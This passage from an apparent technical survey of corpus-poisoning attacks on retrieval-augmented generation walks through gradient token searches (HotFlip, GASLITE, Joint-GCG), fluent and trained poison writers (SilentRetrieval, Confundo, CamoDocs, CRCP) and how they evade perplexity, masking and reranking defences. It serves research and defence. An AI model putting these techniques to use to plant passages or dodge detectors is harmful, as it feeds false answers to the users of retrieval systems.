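where m is the average, |m| its length and u the rescaled average. Subtracting S u removes the part of q that lies along the passage's present direction, since moving further in that direction changes nothing after rescaling. Here n = 2 and |m| = 1, so

g = ((0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0)) / 2 = (0, 0.4)

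Adding g to the second word's vector would move it from (1, 0) to (1, 0.4). No word has that vector, and the nearest one is still "mayor", so rounding to a real word undoes the step. HotFlip instead scores the three possible replacements for the second word:

| New second word | Estimated gain | New average | True similarity | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| girder | 0.80 | (0, 1) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
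| bridge | 0.64 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| river | 0.40 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.99 | 0.39 |

"Girder" has the highest estimate but is the worst of the three replacements. The gradient is accurate only near the starting point, and the long vector for "girder" moves the average past the question's direction. The estimate must be wrong, because a cosine cannot exceed 1 and so no replacement could gain more than 0.40. An attacker who relied on the estimate alone would stop at a cosine of 0.80, but could reach 1.00 with "bridge" by calculating the actual cosines of the top two candidates.

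Real encoders are far more complicated than this one, so the estimates are rough. When Su and colleagues compared estimated and true rankings, the replacement ranked first by the gradient was the best one only 9% of the time, though the best one was in the gradient's top ten 58% of the time. The gradient is therefore accurate enough to produce a shortlist of replacements, but not to identify the best one on it.

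### One passage for many questions

Ebrahimi and colleagues had to preserve the meaning of the text they altered. This was easy when they changed characters, since readers can understand a word despite a typo, but difficult when they replaced whole words. When they required each new word to be a near-synonym with the same part of speech, they could make a sentiment classifier mislabel only 2% of the sentences it had classified correctly. Someone poisoning a corpus writes a new passage, so they have no original meaning to preserve.

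Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) used this freedom in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*. Earlier attacks had aimed a passage at one question or a few. Zhong and colleagues wanted passages that the retriever would return for questions the attacker had never seen. They maximised the average similarity between a passage and a set of training questions:

(1/|Q|) × Σ E(q) · E(a), summed over all questions q in the set Q

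Here E(q) and E(a) are the embeddings of the question and the passage.

In the library example, a single passage can be retrieved for two different questions. The bridge question has the vector (0.6, 0.8), and a question about mayors has the vector (1, 0). A passage pointing midway between them, at (0.894, 0.447), scores about 0.89 with each. Only the bridge record scores higher on the first question, and only the list of mayors scores higher on the second, so a retriever with k = 2 returns the passage for both.

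A single passage cannot closely match questions that have nothing in common, so Zhong and colleagues grouped the training questions with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and made one passage for each group. Each passage had 50 tokens and went through 5,000 replacement steps.

The top-20 rate measures how often at least one planted passage appeared among the top 20 results. It is not an attack success rate, since no generator was involved. Contriever, the retriever used in the main PoisonedRAG experiments, was the most vulnerable. With one planted passage, the rate was 84.2% on unseen Natural Questions queries, and with ten it was 98.1%. DPR and ANCE, which were trained on labelled pairs of questions and passages, were less vulnerable. Their rates with ten passages were between 3.8% and 14.7%, although with 500 passages the rate passed 50% for every retriever tested.

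Passages made from Natural Questions also worked in other collections that used the same retriever. Passages from a set of fifty reached the top 20 for 94.1% of questions in a financial corpus and 69.6% in a corpus of arguments. Optimising for BM25, a sparse retriever, produced passages that repeated one word, such as "what" 50 times, and BM25 never returned them.

A passage made only of optimised tokens doesn't give the generator a false answer, so the attacker must also include a payload that the token search doesn't change. Zhong and colleagues fixed a conspiracy slogan at the start of each passage and optimised only the tokens after it. The top-20 rate on Contriever fell to 11.7% with one passage and was 59.6% with ten.

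### Better searches

HotFlip picks a position at random, so it may pick one where no replacement helps, then pick it again later and repeat the same checks. Su and colleagues proposed approximate greedy gradient descent (AGGD), which spreads its candidates over the whole passage. With a 30-token passage and a budget of 150 checks, AGGD tests the five most promising replacements at each position, whereas HotFlip tests 150 at one position. If none improves the passage, AGGD moves on to the next five at each position. In one comparison, AGGD's shortlist contained the best candidate found by any of the methods over 85% of the time, while HotFlip's contained it less than 13% of the time.

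AGGD's improvement over HotFlip depended on the retriever. With one passage aimed at ANCE, AGGD raised the top-20 rate from 65.7% to 80.9% on Natural Questions and from 76.2% to 93.6% on MS MARCO. Against a version of DPR, both methods stayed near 2% on Natural Questions, barely better than random replacements. AGGD also made little difference inside PoisonedRAG, where it raised the attack success rate on Natural Questions with GPT-4 from 96% to 97%. The attacker in PoisonedRAG already knows the question, which leaves less for HotFlip to improve.

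These top-20 rates look far worse for ANCE than the 1.0% that Zhong and colleagues reported for one passage on Natural Questions. This is probably mainly because Su and colleagues searched a random sample of 10,000 passages, which leaves out more than 99% of the Natural Questions corpus, including most of the passages that answer the test questions. A passage that is moderately similar to many questions can then reach the top 20 because few other passages are more similar. Corpus size matters more here than it did for PoisonedRAG, whose passages are each very similar to a single question.

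GASLITE, which Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) introduced in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, was tested on the full 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO. It starts from a simplification. The average of many dot products with the same passage equals one dot product with the average question:

(1/|Q|) × Σ E(q) · E(a) = (average of E(q)) · E(a)

The search can therefore aim at a single fixed vector, and its cost no longer grows with the number of questions. GASLITE then changes HotFlip in three ways:

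- **Averaged gradients.** It computes the gradient at 50 copies of the trigger, each with one random replacement, and averages them. This makes the estimates less dependent on one exact wording.
- **Several replacements per gradient.** It works through 20 random positions before it computes a new gradient, and rechecks the candidates exactly at each position.
- **A check on the printed text.** An attacker inserts text into a corpus, not tokens. If the search puts the fragments "un" and "der" together, they print as "under", which a tokenizer may read as one token with a different vector. GASLITE discards any candidate that does not survive this round trip.

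In a test on one topic, a single passage crafted by GASLITE ranked in the top ten for 84.6% of the questions it was tuned on. The rate fell to 80.7% with one replacement per gradient, 74.4% without the round-trip check and 71.2% without averaging.

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested nine retrievers against attackers whose knowledge of the questions varied. Each passage began with a fixed message, followed by a 100-token trigger.

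When the attacker knew the exact question, the attacker's passage ranked first for all 50 test questions on every retriever. Adding the question to the message with no other change put it in the top ten for 31% to 96% of questions, depending on the retriever. This worked less well than in PoisonedRAG, probably because the messages here were toxic statements unrelated to the question.

Other attackers knew only a topic, such as Harry Potter, vaccines or mortgages, and had half of the test set's questions about it. With ten passages, about one in a million of the collection, they reached the top ten results for more than half of the remaining questions on six of the nine retrievers. Attackers targeting questions on any subject used 100 passages and reached the top ten for only 5% to 20% of questions on most retrievers.

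Ben-Tov and Sharif tested whether a better search could do more by simulating a perfect one. They placed vectors exactly at the averages of the question groups, without finding text that would produce them. For topic attacks, GASLITE achieved most of what these ideal vectors did. An attacker with ten passages is therefore limited mainly by how widely the questions are spread, and less by the difficulty of finding the right words.

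They also tested the passages on Open WebUI, a chat application whose default retriever is the public model MiniLM. The corpus was the seven Harry Potter books, and the ten poisoned passages were the same ones used in the MS MARCO experiment. For 65% of 20 questions about the character, the three retrieved passages included at least one poisoned passage, compared with 5% for the message without triggers. The answers turned negative about him in 35% of cases. This is well below the retrieval rate, as one would expect when the attacker tunes only for retrieval and the payload is only an opinion.

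### Why some retrievers are easier to attack

Much of the difference comes from whether a retriever uses the dot product, which gives longer vectors higher scores, or the cosine, which does not. If the midway passage in the library example kept its direction but became three times as long, its dot product with both questions would rise from 0.89 to 2.68. No genuine passage of length 1 can score above 1, so the planted passage would rank first for both questions.

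This happens with Contriever. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas later found that its embeddings of poisoned passages had an average length of 8.51, against 1.69 for ordinary passages. Zhong and colleagues had already tried shortening every passage vector longer than a set limit. With a limit of 1.75, the top-20 rate for 50 poisoned passages fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, while ordinary retrieval accuracy fell only from 56.7% to 53.4%.

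An attacker who knows about such a check can add a penalty for long vectors to the objective. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested this on Contriever-MS, a version of Contriever trained further on MS MARCO. Their filter removed any passage whose vector was longer than the longest vector of an honest passage. The penalty brought the share of questions with a poisoned passage in the top ten back up from about zero to 9.6%, but the attack still lost much of its advantage.

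Retrievers that use cosine similarity also differ in how easy they are to attack. In some, the vectors of all texts lie within a narrow cone, so even two random texts look similar. E5, one of the nine retrievers, has this property and was easier to attack than MiniLM, whose vectors are spread more evenly. A narrow cone plausibly allows one passage to be close to more questions. Ben-Tov and Sharif present this as a correlation across a few models and leave the cause open.

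Because so many studies use Contriever, their results probably overstate how easily a trigger can capture questions in general. The choice of retriever matters less for attacks on one known question, where GASLITE succeeded on all nine retrievers.

### What the reproduction found

In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) repeated the 2023 experiments. The original code took about four hours to craft one 50-token passage on a modern graphics processor. They computed the passage's similarity to the average of each batch of questions instead of to each question separately, a simplification GASLITE also uses. This change and batch processing together cut the time to 15 minutes.

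The speed cost little. These are the top-20 rates on Natural Questions for 50 passages:

| Retriever | Reported in 2023 | Original code, rerun | Faster version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Contriever-MS | 80.9% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| ANCE | 34.3% | 34.5% | 43.4% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 28.3% | 24.4% | 31.5% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 18.8% | 7.0% | 12.0% |

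The rerun reproduced most of the original results. The largest discrepancy was for a single passage against Contriever-MS, where the rerun gave 48.4% and the 2023 paper reported 0.5%. Li and colleagues suspect a typing error in the 2023 paper and asked about it, but had received no answer. Results for single passages also vary widely by chance. The faster version's rate against Contriever had a standard deviation of 19.9 points over five runs that differed only in their random starting points.

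How a retriever was trained and how much room it leaves for long vectors seem to explain its resistance to the attack better than its age does. The paper reports that the attack weakens against more advanced and recent retrievers, and its evidence includes Dragon+, whose vectors for poisoned passages were only slightly longer than those for ordinary ones (70.87 against 65.65). But the most resistant retriever in the table is a version of DPR from 2020, and Contriever, which is newer, is the easiest target.

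Li and colleagues then removed the attacker's access to the target retriever. They made passages with each of seven retrievers and tested them on the others. Most of the top-20 rates were 0.0%. Zhong and colleagues had found the same on a smaller scale. Even passages made with Contriever succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against Contriever-MS, a further-trained version of the same model. An operator who trains a public retriever further on private data may therefore be safe from passages tuned to the public version. However, both papers tested only passages made entirely of tuned tokens, and a passage that also contains relevant prose can behave differently.

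They also tested an attacker who does not know the questions. This attacker groups passages from the corpus and targets the average passage of each group, assuming that questions will lie near the texts that answer them. The tests used two small corpora, of 8,674 and 57,638 passages. Planting passages equal to 0.01% of the corpus, or one passage in the first and about six in the second, gave top-20 success rates above 80% against Contriever and Contriever-MS. Planting more passages, up to 0.5% of the corpus, generally raised success, but both versions of DPR and Dragon+ were hardly affected. Not knowing the questions therefore hinders the attacker far more against some retrievers than others.

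### Optimising for the retriever and the generator together

The searches described so far tune a passage only for retrieval and rely on the payload to produce the attacker's answer. An attacker who can read the generator's parameters can also tune the passage to make the generator give that answer. GCG, the jailbreaking method mentioned earlier, does this with the same shortlist-and-recheck procedure. But a replacement that helps with the generator may lower the passage's ranking so much that it is no longer retrieved. LIAR (2024) tunes one half of the trigger for the retriever and then the other half for the generator.

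Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Joint-GCG*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, choose each replacement with both models in view. They minimise

L = (1 − α) × L_gen + α × L_ret

L_ret is the negative cosine similarity between the passage and the question. L_gen is the negative log probability that the generator gives the target answer, and it counts only while the passage is retrieved. The weight α is between 0 and 1.

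Adding the two gradients is not straightforward, since they come as tables of different shapes. Each has a row for every token in the trigger and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and the two models have different vocabularies and divide text differently. Joint-GCG converts the retriever's table in two stages:

1. **Matching the vocabularies.** A small neural network learns to map the generator's token vectors into the retriever's space. The method then writes each retriever token as a weighted mixture of generator tokens. These weights convert the retriever's columns into generator columns.
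2. **Matching the token boundaries.** The method passes each retriever token's gradient down to its characters, then averages over the characters in each generator token. Suppose the retriever reads "ironwork" as "iron" and "work", with gradients of 0.5 and 0.1 for some replacement, and the generator reads it as "ironw" and "ork". If every character takes the value of its retriever token, "ironw" gets (4 × 0.5 + 0.1) / 5 = 0.42 and "ork" gets 0.1.

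The method then sets α from the ranking, using the formula α = 1 − 1/(1 + e^(−P)), where P is the planted passage's lead over the best honest passage divided by the average gap between neighbouring results. When the two passages are level, α is 0.5 and both models count equally. When the planted passage leads by two average gaps, α falls to 0.12 and the search concentrates on the generator. When it trails by two gaps, α rises to 0.88.

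Wang and colleagues planted one passage per question and tested two open generators from 2024, Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B. These are the attack success rates with Contriever as the retriever:

| Test set and generator | Untuned passage | GCG | LIAR | Joint-GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Llama3 | 50% | 72% | 89% | 92% |
| Natural Questions, Qwen2 | 34% | 70% | 86% | 95% |
| MS MARCO, Llama3 | 51% | 90% | 89% | 94% |
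| MS MARCO, Qwen2 | 49% | 91% | 95% | 96% |
| HotpotQA, Llama3 | 59% | 90% | 92% | 97% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2 | 60% | 97% | 98% | 99% |

Joint-GCG's reported gain of up to 25 points is over GCG on Natural Questions with Qwen2. GCG did badly there because the retriever returned only 72% of its passages. LIAR has less of this problem, and Joint-GCG beats it by at most 9 points. Converting between vocabularies and token boundaries also contributes little. Removing this step lowered success by at most 2.3 points, and in one case not at all.

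The attack also relies on seeing the passages retrieved alongside the poisoned one, which PoisonedRAG did not need. This is a reasonable assumption because many systems cite their sources, but the attack is much weaker without that access. When Wang and colleagues tuned passages against an invented set of competing documents, the success rate on MS MARCO with Contriever and Llama3 dropped from 94% to 62%. The rate without tuning was 51%, so tuning lost about three-quarters of its benefit.

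### Transfer to unseen models

*Joint-GCG* reports strong transfer between retrievers, which seems to contradict the near-zero rates in the reproduction study, but most of this apparent transfer comes from ordinary text that any retriever would find relevant. Contriever retrieved passages tuned on BGE, another public retriever, for 96% of MS MARCO questions, slightly below the 98% for untuned passages. BGE retrieved passages tuned on Contriever for 87% of questions, compared with 70% for untuned passages.

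Tuning passages on one generator helped only modestly against another. With BGE as the retriever, passages tuned on Llama3 succeeded on 41% of MS MARCO questions when Qwen2 was the generator, compared with 27% for untuned passages and 92% for passages tuned on Qwen2 itself. Passages tuned on Qwen2 also succeeded on 41% of questions with Llama3, compared with 31% for untuned passages. Tuning on an open model raised the success rate against GPT-4o, whose parameters are private, by 2 percentage points.

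An attacker therefore needs the parameters of the retriever, or of a close enough copy. These are often easy to get. Ben-Tov and Sharif counted more than 300 million downloads of MiniLM by February 2025, and an attacker who guesses that a system uses it can prepare passages without querying the system. The generator's parameters are harder to get when the operator rents a commercial model, and the results for GPT-4o give little reason to tune passages on a substitute model.

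The method's other weakness is that the tuned part of a passage usually reads as a string of unrelated words and fragments, with a few that fit the topic, because the search rewards only similarity. One passage that Zhong and colleagues made for a group of basketball questions included "bulls" and "russell" among dozens of words unrelated to the sport. Scoring text by its probability under GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, separated such passages from Wikipedia text almost perfectly. That separation holds when attackers ignore fluency, but Ben-Tov and Sharif kept most of GASLITE's success after such a filter by adding a fluency term to the search.

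## Fluent poison and the limits of perplexity filters

Calling an attack stealthy means little without naming the detector, because stealth depends on the detector and its threshold. Papers on corpus poisoning often treat it as a property of the text alone. A black-box PoisonedRAG passage is normal English, so it passes a check for garbled text, but it opens with a copy of the question, so a search for repeated questions finds it easily. A garbled passage with no trace of the question would fail the first check and pass the second.

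### How a perplexity filter works

A perplexity filter flags text that a language model finds improbable. A scoring model, often a small one such as GPT-2, reads the passage from left to right and assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. For a passage of n tokens, w_1 to w_n, the perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(w_i | w_1, …, w_{i−1}))

Perplexity equals 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities a language model assigns to the tokens in a text. A perplexity of 25 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens.

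Suppose the scoring model gives the five words of "the bridge opened in 1921" probabilities of 0.1, 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.004. Their product is 10^−7, so the perplexity is the fifth root of 10^7, or about 25. The words of "bridge girder opened mayor under" might have probabilities of 0.001, 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.00001 and 0.0001. Their product is 10^−20, so the perplexity is 10,000.

The operator then needs a threshold. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of clean Natural Questions passages. The mean was 28.4, and 95% of passages scored below 48.6. Rounding 48.6 up to 50 gives a threshold that removes the garbled string and keeps the sentence about 1921. It also removes nearly 5% of clean passages, or up to 18,000 of the 361,000 in the corpus Qian used.

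The true sentence, with 1887 in place of 1921, has the same perplexity if the model gives both years the same probability. A model that had learned the date might give 1887 a probability of 0.4, which would lower the true sentence's perplexity to 10. But in a passage of 100 tokens, that hundredfold difference in one probability changes the perplexity by only about 5%, far less than clean passages differ from one another.

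Averaging can hide garbled text too. Suppose the ordinary tokens in a 100-token passage would score 25 on their own and the garbled ones 10,000. If 20 tokens are garbled, the passage scores about 83 and the filter removes it, but if only ten are, it scores about 46 and gets through.

### Passages written by a language model

A perplexity filter looks for improbable words. It has little to detect in a payload that GPT-4 wrote, because language models write by choosing probable words, or in a question placed in front of the payload, which is also normal text.

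Zou and colleagues compared the perplexity of PoisonedRAG passages with that of the clean corpus and found that the poisoned passages did not generally score higher. Any threshold that caught most of them also flagged a large share of clean text. The white-box version, in which some of the trigger's words are replaced, was only slightly easier to detect than the black-box version.

If poisoned passages usually have lower perplexity than clean ones, a filter that flags high perplexity has an AUROC below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. This probably happens with Confundo, an attack that trains a model to write poison. Its passages had an average perplexity of 13.1, compared with 23.4 for the corpus they targeted. An operator could also flag unusually low perplexity, but boilerplate and repetitive records score low too, and an attacker could aim for the middle of the clean range.

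Qian reports a very different result for PoisonedRAG, with a perplexity of 412.6 and 78.6% of passages above the threshold. Qian rebuilt the attack and does not say which version, but it took 12 minutes per passage, which suggests the white-box version, since the black-box one needs no search. This would not fully resolve the conflict, because Zou and colleagues found even the white-box version hard to detect. It is also unclear how Zou and colleagues computed perplexity, because the model they name, cl100k_base, is OpenAI's tokenizer and does not assign probabilities.

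### Gradient search with a limit on perplexity

GASLITE showed that a token search can include a term for fluency. SilentRetrieval, published at the KDD conference in 2026, combines such a search with a payload that gives the target answer. The attacker needs the retriever's parameters but not the generator's.

The attacker starts with the passage that the retriever already ranks first for the target question, adjusted to about 100 tokens. Ranking this passage higher is not the aim. Adding a false claim changes the whole passage's embedding, and the search prepares the passage so that it will still rank well afterwards. It maximises

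similarity to the question − 0.1 × max(0, PPL − 50)

The second term is zero up to the threshold, so a perplexity of 49 does not lower a candidate's score. Suppose one candidate has a similarity of 0.80 and a perplexity of 45, and another has 0.90 and 53. The first scores 0.80 and the second 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, so the search ranks the first higher. It also rejects any final choice with a perplexity above 50.

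HotFlip replaces one token at a time, which makes fluency hard to maintain because a new noun may need a new verb. SilentRetrieval picks the three positions with the largest gradients, lists ten candidate tokens for each, and tests combinations that change all three at once. At similar perplexity, this put 84.6% of the finished passages in the top ten, compared with 79.8% for single replacements.

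The language model Llama-2-7B-Chat then writes up to five candidate sentences that continue the passage in the same style and assert the target answer. Automatic checks discard those that do not support the answer, stray from the topic or push the perplexity over 50. The attacker adds the remaining sentence closest in topic to the passage. Without the earlier token search, only 38.2% of the passages reached the top ten.

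The paper's subtitle calls the poisoning semantically preserving, but the search objective measures only perplexity and similarity to the question. It has no term for the original passage's meaning.

With one poisoned passage per Natural Questions query, Contriever as the retriever and Llama-2-7B-Chat as the generator, the attack succeeded on 57.5% of questions. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4 classified the answer as endorsing the false claim. A looser test, which checked whether the target answer appeared in the output, gave a success rate of 68.9%. The poisoned passages had an average perplexity of 32.4. In the same setup, Joint-GCG succeeded on 62.8% of questions, but its passages had an average perplexity of 156.3.

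Qian also tested four detectors. This table gives the share of each attack's passages that they flagged:

| Detector | Zhong and colleagues' attack | PoisonedRAG | GASLITE | SilentRetrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 50 | 94.2% | 78.6% | 12.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4 asked to filter passages | 89.3% | 71.4% | 24.6% | 14.2% |
| Simplified RAGuard | 67.8% | 52.3% | 41.7% | 34.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 72.4% | 58.9% | 38.4% | 31.6% |

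RAGuard here is a classifier that Qian trained on Zhong and colleagues' passages. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding lies from the embeddings of typical clean text, allowing for how much clean embeddings vary in each direction. The perplexity filter flags SilentRetrieval's passages less than twice as often as clean ones. It still catches a few because the defender's software prepares and scores the text slightly differently from the attacker's.

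A stricter filter would not solve the problem. When the attacker lowered the perplexity limit from 50 to 30, the attack's success rate fell only from 57.5% to 49.2%. A filter with a threshold of 30 would also probably remove a large share of the corpus, since clean passages average 28.4.

The attack did worse in several other conditions. About a third of its successes disappeared when the user rephrased the question. With five other retrievers, passages tuned on Contriever still reached the top ten for 57% to 73% of questions, but the success rate fell to between 35% and 44%. Some failures involved well-known constants such as the speed of light, where the generator relied on what it had learned in training. Defences that accept fluent text but limit its effect also helped. When the generator answered from each of ten passages separately and took a majority vote, the success rate dropped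 to 31.4%. Adding a reranker and keyword search reduced it to 21.3%, but responses took 11 times as long as normal. All four generators tested date from 2023 or earlier, so these rates may not hold for current models.

### Training a model to write the poison

SilentRetrieval runs a new search for every passage. In the preprint *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead train a small model, Qwen3-0.6b, to write poison for any question they give it. The attacker has no access to the target system, even to query it, so other models stand in for its retriever and generator during training.

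For each training question, the model writes several short passages. The training software scores each passage and adjusts the model so that higher-scoring passages become more likely. The score adds up four rewards:

- **Retrieval:** how many words the passage shares with the question, and how similar the two are under three public embedding models.
- **Generation:** whether a stand-in generator gives the target answer when it sees only this passage.
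- **Rephrasing:** the same two measures, averaged over paraphrases of the question.
- **Fluency:** the negative of the passage's perplexity.

Training also splits passages at random and rewards the better half, to prepare for systems that cut documents into pieces.

On questions about the Harry Potter books, with Llama3-8b as the target generator, one passage of about 31 words succeeded 88% of the time. AuthChain, the next best attack tested, succeeded 54% of the time with passages almost four times as long. The retriever in this test was one of the three used in training, which favours the attack, but retrieval was also nearly perfect with retrievers not used in training, including the sparse retriever BM25. Success stayed between 86% and 92% across generators that included Gemini 2.5 Pro.

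Writing fluently did not reduce this attacker's success. Removing the perplexity reward raised average perplexity from 13.1 to 64.1 and lowered success against Llama3-8b from 88% to 72%. In SilentRetrieval, however, a tighter limit on perplexity reduced success. A likely reason for the difference is that a token search starts with fluent text and makes it less fluent to raise its ranking, while a trained writer can find a different sentence that is both fluent and relevant.

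Confundo succeeds less often when the system paraphrases the poisoned text. With Llama3-8b, its success rate fell to 76% when a model paraphrased the retrieved passages, and to 73% when the model paraphrased the questions too. A reranker reduced the rate to 78%. On questions from a news dataset, Confundo succeeded on 83% of those used in training and 74% of new ones.

Hu and colleagues report perplexity scores but do not run a filter at a set threshold, so they give no detection rate. Their examples also show that perplexity can be a poor measure of how natural a passage seems to a reader. A passage from another attack, PR-Attack, repeats the question's words several times without punctuation, yet it has a lower perplexity than a Joint-GCG passage of ordinary sentences with one stray word at the end. Repetition makes the next word easy to predict, and Confundo's own example is also repetitive,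 stating its false answer three times in three short sentences.

### Hiding poison among ordinary content

The preprint *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack designed to evade a different kind of detector, which looks for retrieved passages whose embeddings form a tight group, a sign that one person wrote them all for one question. The attack spreads the embeddings apart and leaves the question out of the passages. The attacker does not need access to the target's retriever or generator, but must know the true answer and have an encoder to stand in for the retriever.

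A language model drafts ordinary texts that support the true answer and adversarial texts that support the false one. The attacker cuts both into pieces and pairs them up. In each ordinary piece, the attack replaces tokens to increase

L = (1/β) × Σ |e_j − c|

where β is the number of pieces, e_j is the embedding of piece j, and c is their average. Two pieces with the same vector, (0.6, 0.8), have L = 0. If one moves to (1, 0), the average becomes (0.8, 0.4) and L rises to 0.45. A gradient estimate like HotFlip's produces a list of replacements, a small language model keeps those with the lowest perplexity, and the attack picks the one that spreads the pieces most. It then joins each altered piece to an adversarial piece, which it leaves unchanged.

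CamoDocs disguises the embeddings of its passages but does not make their text fluent. Even with the perplexity step, the passages had an average perplexity of about 400 under GPT-2, down from 739 without it. That is eight times Qian's threshold, so a simple perplexity filter would probably remove most of them. One example, supposedly about a musician, mentions Snapchat and PowerShell. Yet on HotpotQA the attack succeeded on about 71% of questions when a language model screened the passages. The screen easily caught injected instructions, but CamoDocs doesn't use any.

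Jung and colleagues planted ten passages per question and ran seven defences one at a time, including majority voting, reranking and a check for repeated questions. These are the average success rates with Qwen3-8B as the generator:

| Attack | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 46% | 46% | 45% |
| CamoDocs | 63% | 35% | 25% |
| CamoDocs with the question added | 54% | 49% | 50% |

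CamoDocs beats PoisonedRAG only on HotpotQA, where PoisonedRAG's payloads also ranked well without the question. On the other two datasets, leaving out the question weakens the attack overall, except against a defence that looks for the question. Success also varied with the retriever, averaging 61% against Contriever and 41% against OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 with Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA. Newer generators did not stop the attack on HotpotQA, where it averaged 62% success with GPT-5.4-mini and 55% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

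### Checking individual words by masking them

A few strange words can have little effect on a passage's average perplexity, so token-masking detectors such as GMTP and RAGMask look for unnatural tokens individually. The basic test hides a token and uses a model trained to fill gaps to estimate how likely the original was, given the words on both sides. In "the iron ___ opened in 1887", "bridge" is much more likely than "mayor". Rare names also get low probabilities, so a detector needs a way to choose which tokens to test. One option is to test those that contribute most to the passage's similarity to the question, because a gradient-made trigger works by raising that similarity.

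Neither Qian nor Hu and colleagues tested such a detector, so what it would find in their attacks can only be inferred from how the passages are made. It should easily find the tuned strings of Zhong and colleagues. CamoDocs passages also contain plainly misplaced words, but these are chosen to spread embeddings apart rather than to match the question, so a detector that tests only the tokens most important for retrieval could miss them.

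SilentRetrieval is harder to detect. Its replaced tokens do affect retrieval, so the detector would test the right ones, but the search changes three at a time and keeps combinations that fit together. When the detector hides one, the other two still make it look plausible. Confundo and black-box PoisonedRAG have no replaced tokens to find. In a Confundo passage that repeats its claim, the hidden word may be unusually easy to guess because it also appears in the next sentence.

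### Whether wording can reveal fluent poison

There is a general argument that detectors of this kind must fail. A surface statistic depends only on the words in a passage, not on whether they are true. If an attacker copies the library's true record of the bridge's opening and changes 1887 to 1921, the two texts differ by one token, and almost any year would fit in its place. Their scores will be nearly the same however elaborate the statistic is, so no threshold can separate the true passage from the false one.

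The argument holds as a claim about falsehood, apart from a small effect when the scoring model has already learned the date. But an operator wants to find poison, which has to do more than be false. The altered copy would reach the generator alongside the true record, with nothing to make the generator favour 1921. Attackers therefore add to the text. PoisonedRAG adds the question, CorruptRAG a claim that the old answer is out of date, AuthChain an endorsement and a recent date, and Confundo repetition. These additions create patterns in how the poison is written, which a detector can learn without any information about the bridge.

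Qian's results give this reply some support. The two detectors that do not depend on fluency flagged about a third of SilentRetrieval's passages, although the classifier had been trained only on garbled ones. However, the paper doesn't report either detector's false-positive rate, so they may also flag many clean passages. In a separate test, ten annotators with research experience in language processing rated 150 SilentRetrieval passages and 150 clean ones. Their combined ratings marked 14.7% of the SilentRetrieval passages and 7.3% of the clean ones as suspicious. A gap that large could arise by chance about 6% of the time.

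A regularity is specific to one method of attack, and an attacker who learns that a detector relies on it can remove it. Doing so weakens the attack, and the experiments partly measure by how much. Leaving out the question halved CamoDocs' average success on MS MARCO, and SilentRetrieval lost about eight points by staying below a perplexity of 30. Detectors can therefore make fluent poison less effective even when they cannot reliably find it.

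Fluent poison is easiest to use when no true passage competes with it, as with Thomas Germain's page about hot dogs. He did not need a tuned trigger, and a detector trained on the patterns of automated attacks would have had little to recognise.

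## How attacks fare with chunking, reranking and hybrid retrieval

Most of the success rates so far come from a short pipeline that indexes the poisoned passage whole, ranks it with one dense retriever, and sends the top few results straight to the generator. Many deployed systems also split documents before indexing them, combine embeddings with word matching, and rerank the results. On popular subjects, their collections may also hold many passages that state the true answer. Any of these differences can break an attack that works in the short pipeline, although none of them checks whether a passage is true.

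### Splitting and reranking

Splitting documents into pieces, called chunking, can separate a retrieval trigger from its payload. In the library example, the poisoned passage was a copy of the bridge question followed by a sentence about the mayor cutting the ribbon in 1921. The whole passage scored 0.89 and reached the generator. If chunking splits the passage between these two parts, the question scores 1.00 and the sentence scores 0.60. With k = 2, the retriever then returns the copied question and the true record, which scores 0.96, so the false answer does not reach the generator.

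An attacker can avoid this by making every sentence work alone. In the first example, the plain statement that the bridge opened in 1921 scored 0.936, so a document made of several such statements would still work if chunking split it between any two of them.

A reranker is usually a cross-encoder, a model that reads the question and one passage together instead of comparing their separate vectors. A string of tokens tuned to one retriever's vectors is unlikely to score well with a reranker, just as such strings rarely worked on other retrievers. A fluent passage that answers the question directly should do better, because developers train rerankers to put such passages first.

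Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, a preprint, measured the combined effect. They ran three existing attacks and their own, CRCP (Chunk-aware and Rerank-Consistent Poisoning), in a short pipeline and then in one with chunking and reranking. These are the attack success rates with GPT-4o, before and after adding the two steps:

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
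|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 88% → 13% | 88% → 17% | 85% → 15% |
| The RAG Paradox, black-box | 90% → 15% | 85% → 15% | 89% → 16% |
| Joint-GCG | 94% → 32% | 94% → 35% | 90% → 36% |
| CRCP | 93% → 92% | 93% → 92% | 90% → 89% |

CRCP starts with a draft by GPT-4o that discusses the question, leads to the target answer and makes sense by itself. The attack then splits the draft in several ways, scores every chunk, and uses gradients to choose token replacements, much as HotFlip does. The score for a chunk is

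1.0 × retriever similarity + 2.0 × reranker score + 0.5 × coherence − 0.3 × boundary loss

Coherence is the average similarity between the chunk's words, read in context, and the question. Boundary loss is the change in the chunk's similarity to the question when the cut moves by a random distance. If moving the cut lowers the similarity from 0.80 to 0.50, the boundary loss of 0.30 is multiplied by 0.3, and the chunk loses 0.09 points. After the search, the attack assembles the document from passages that can each stand alone.

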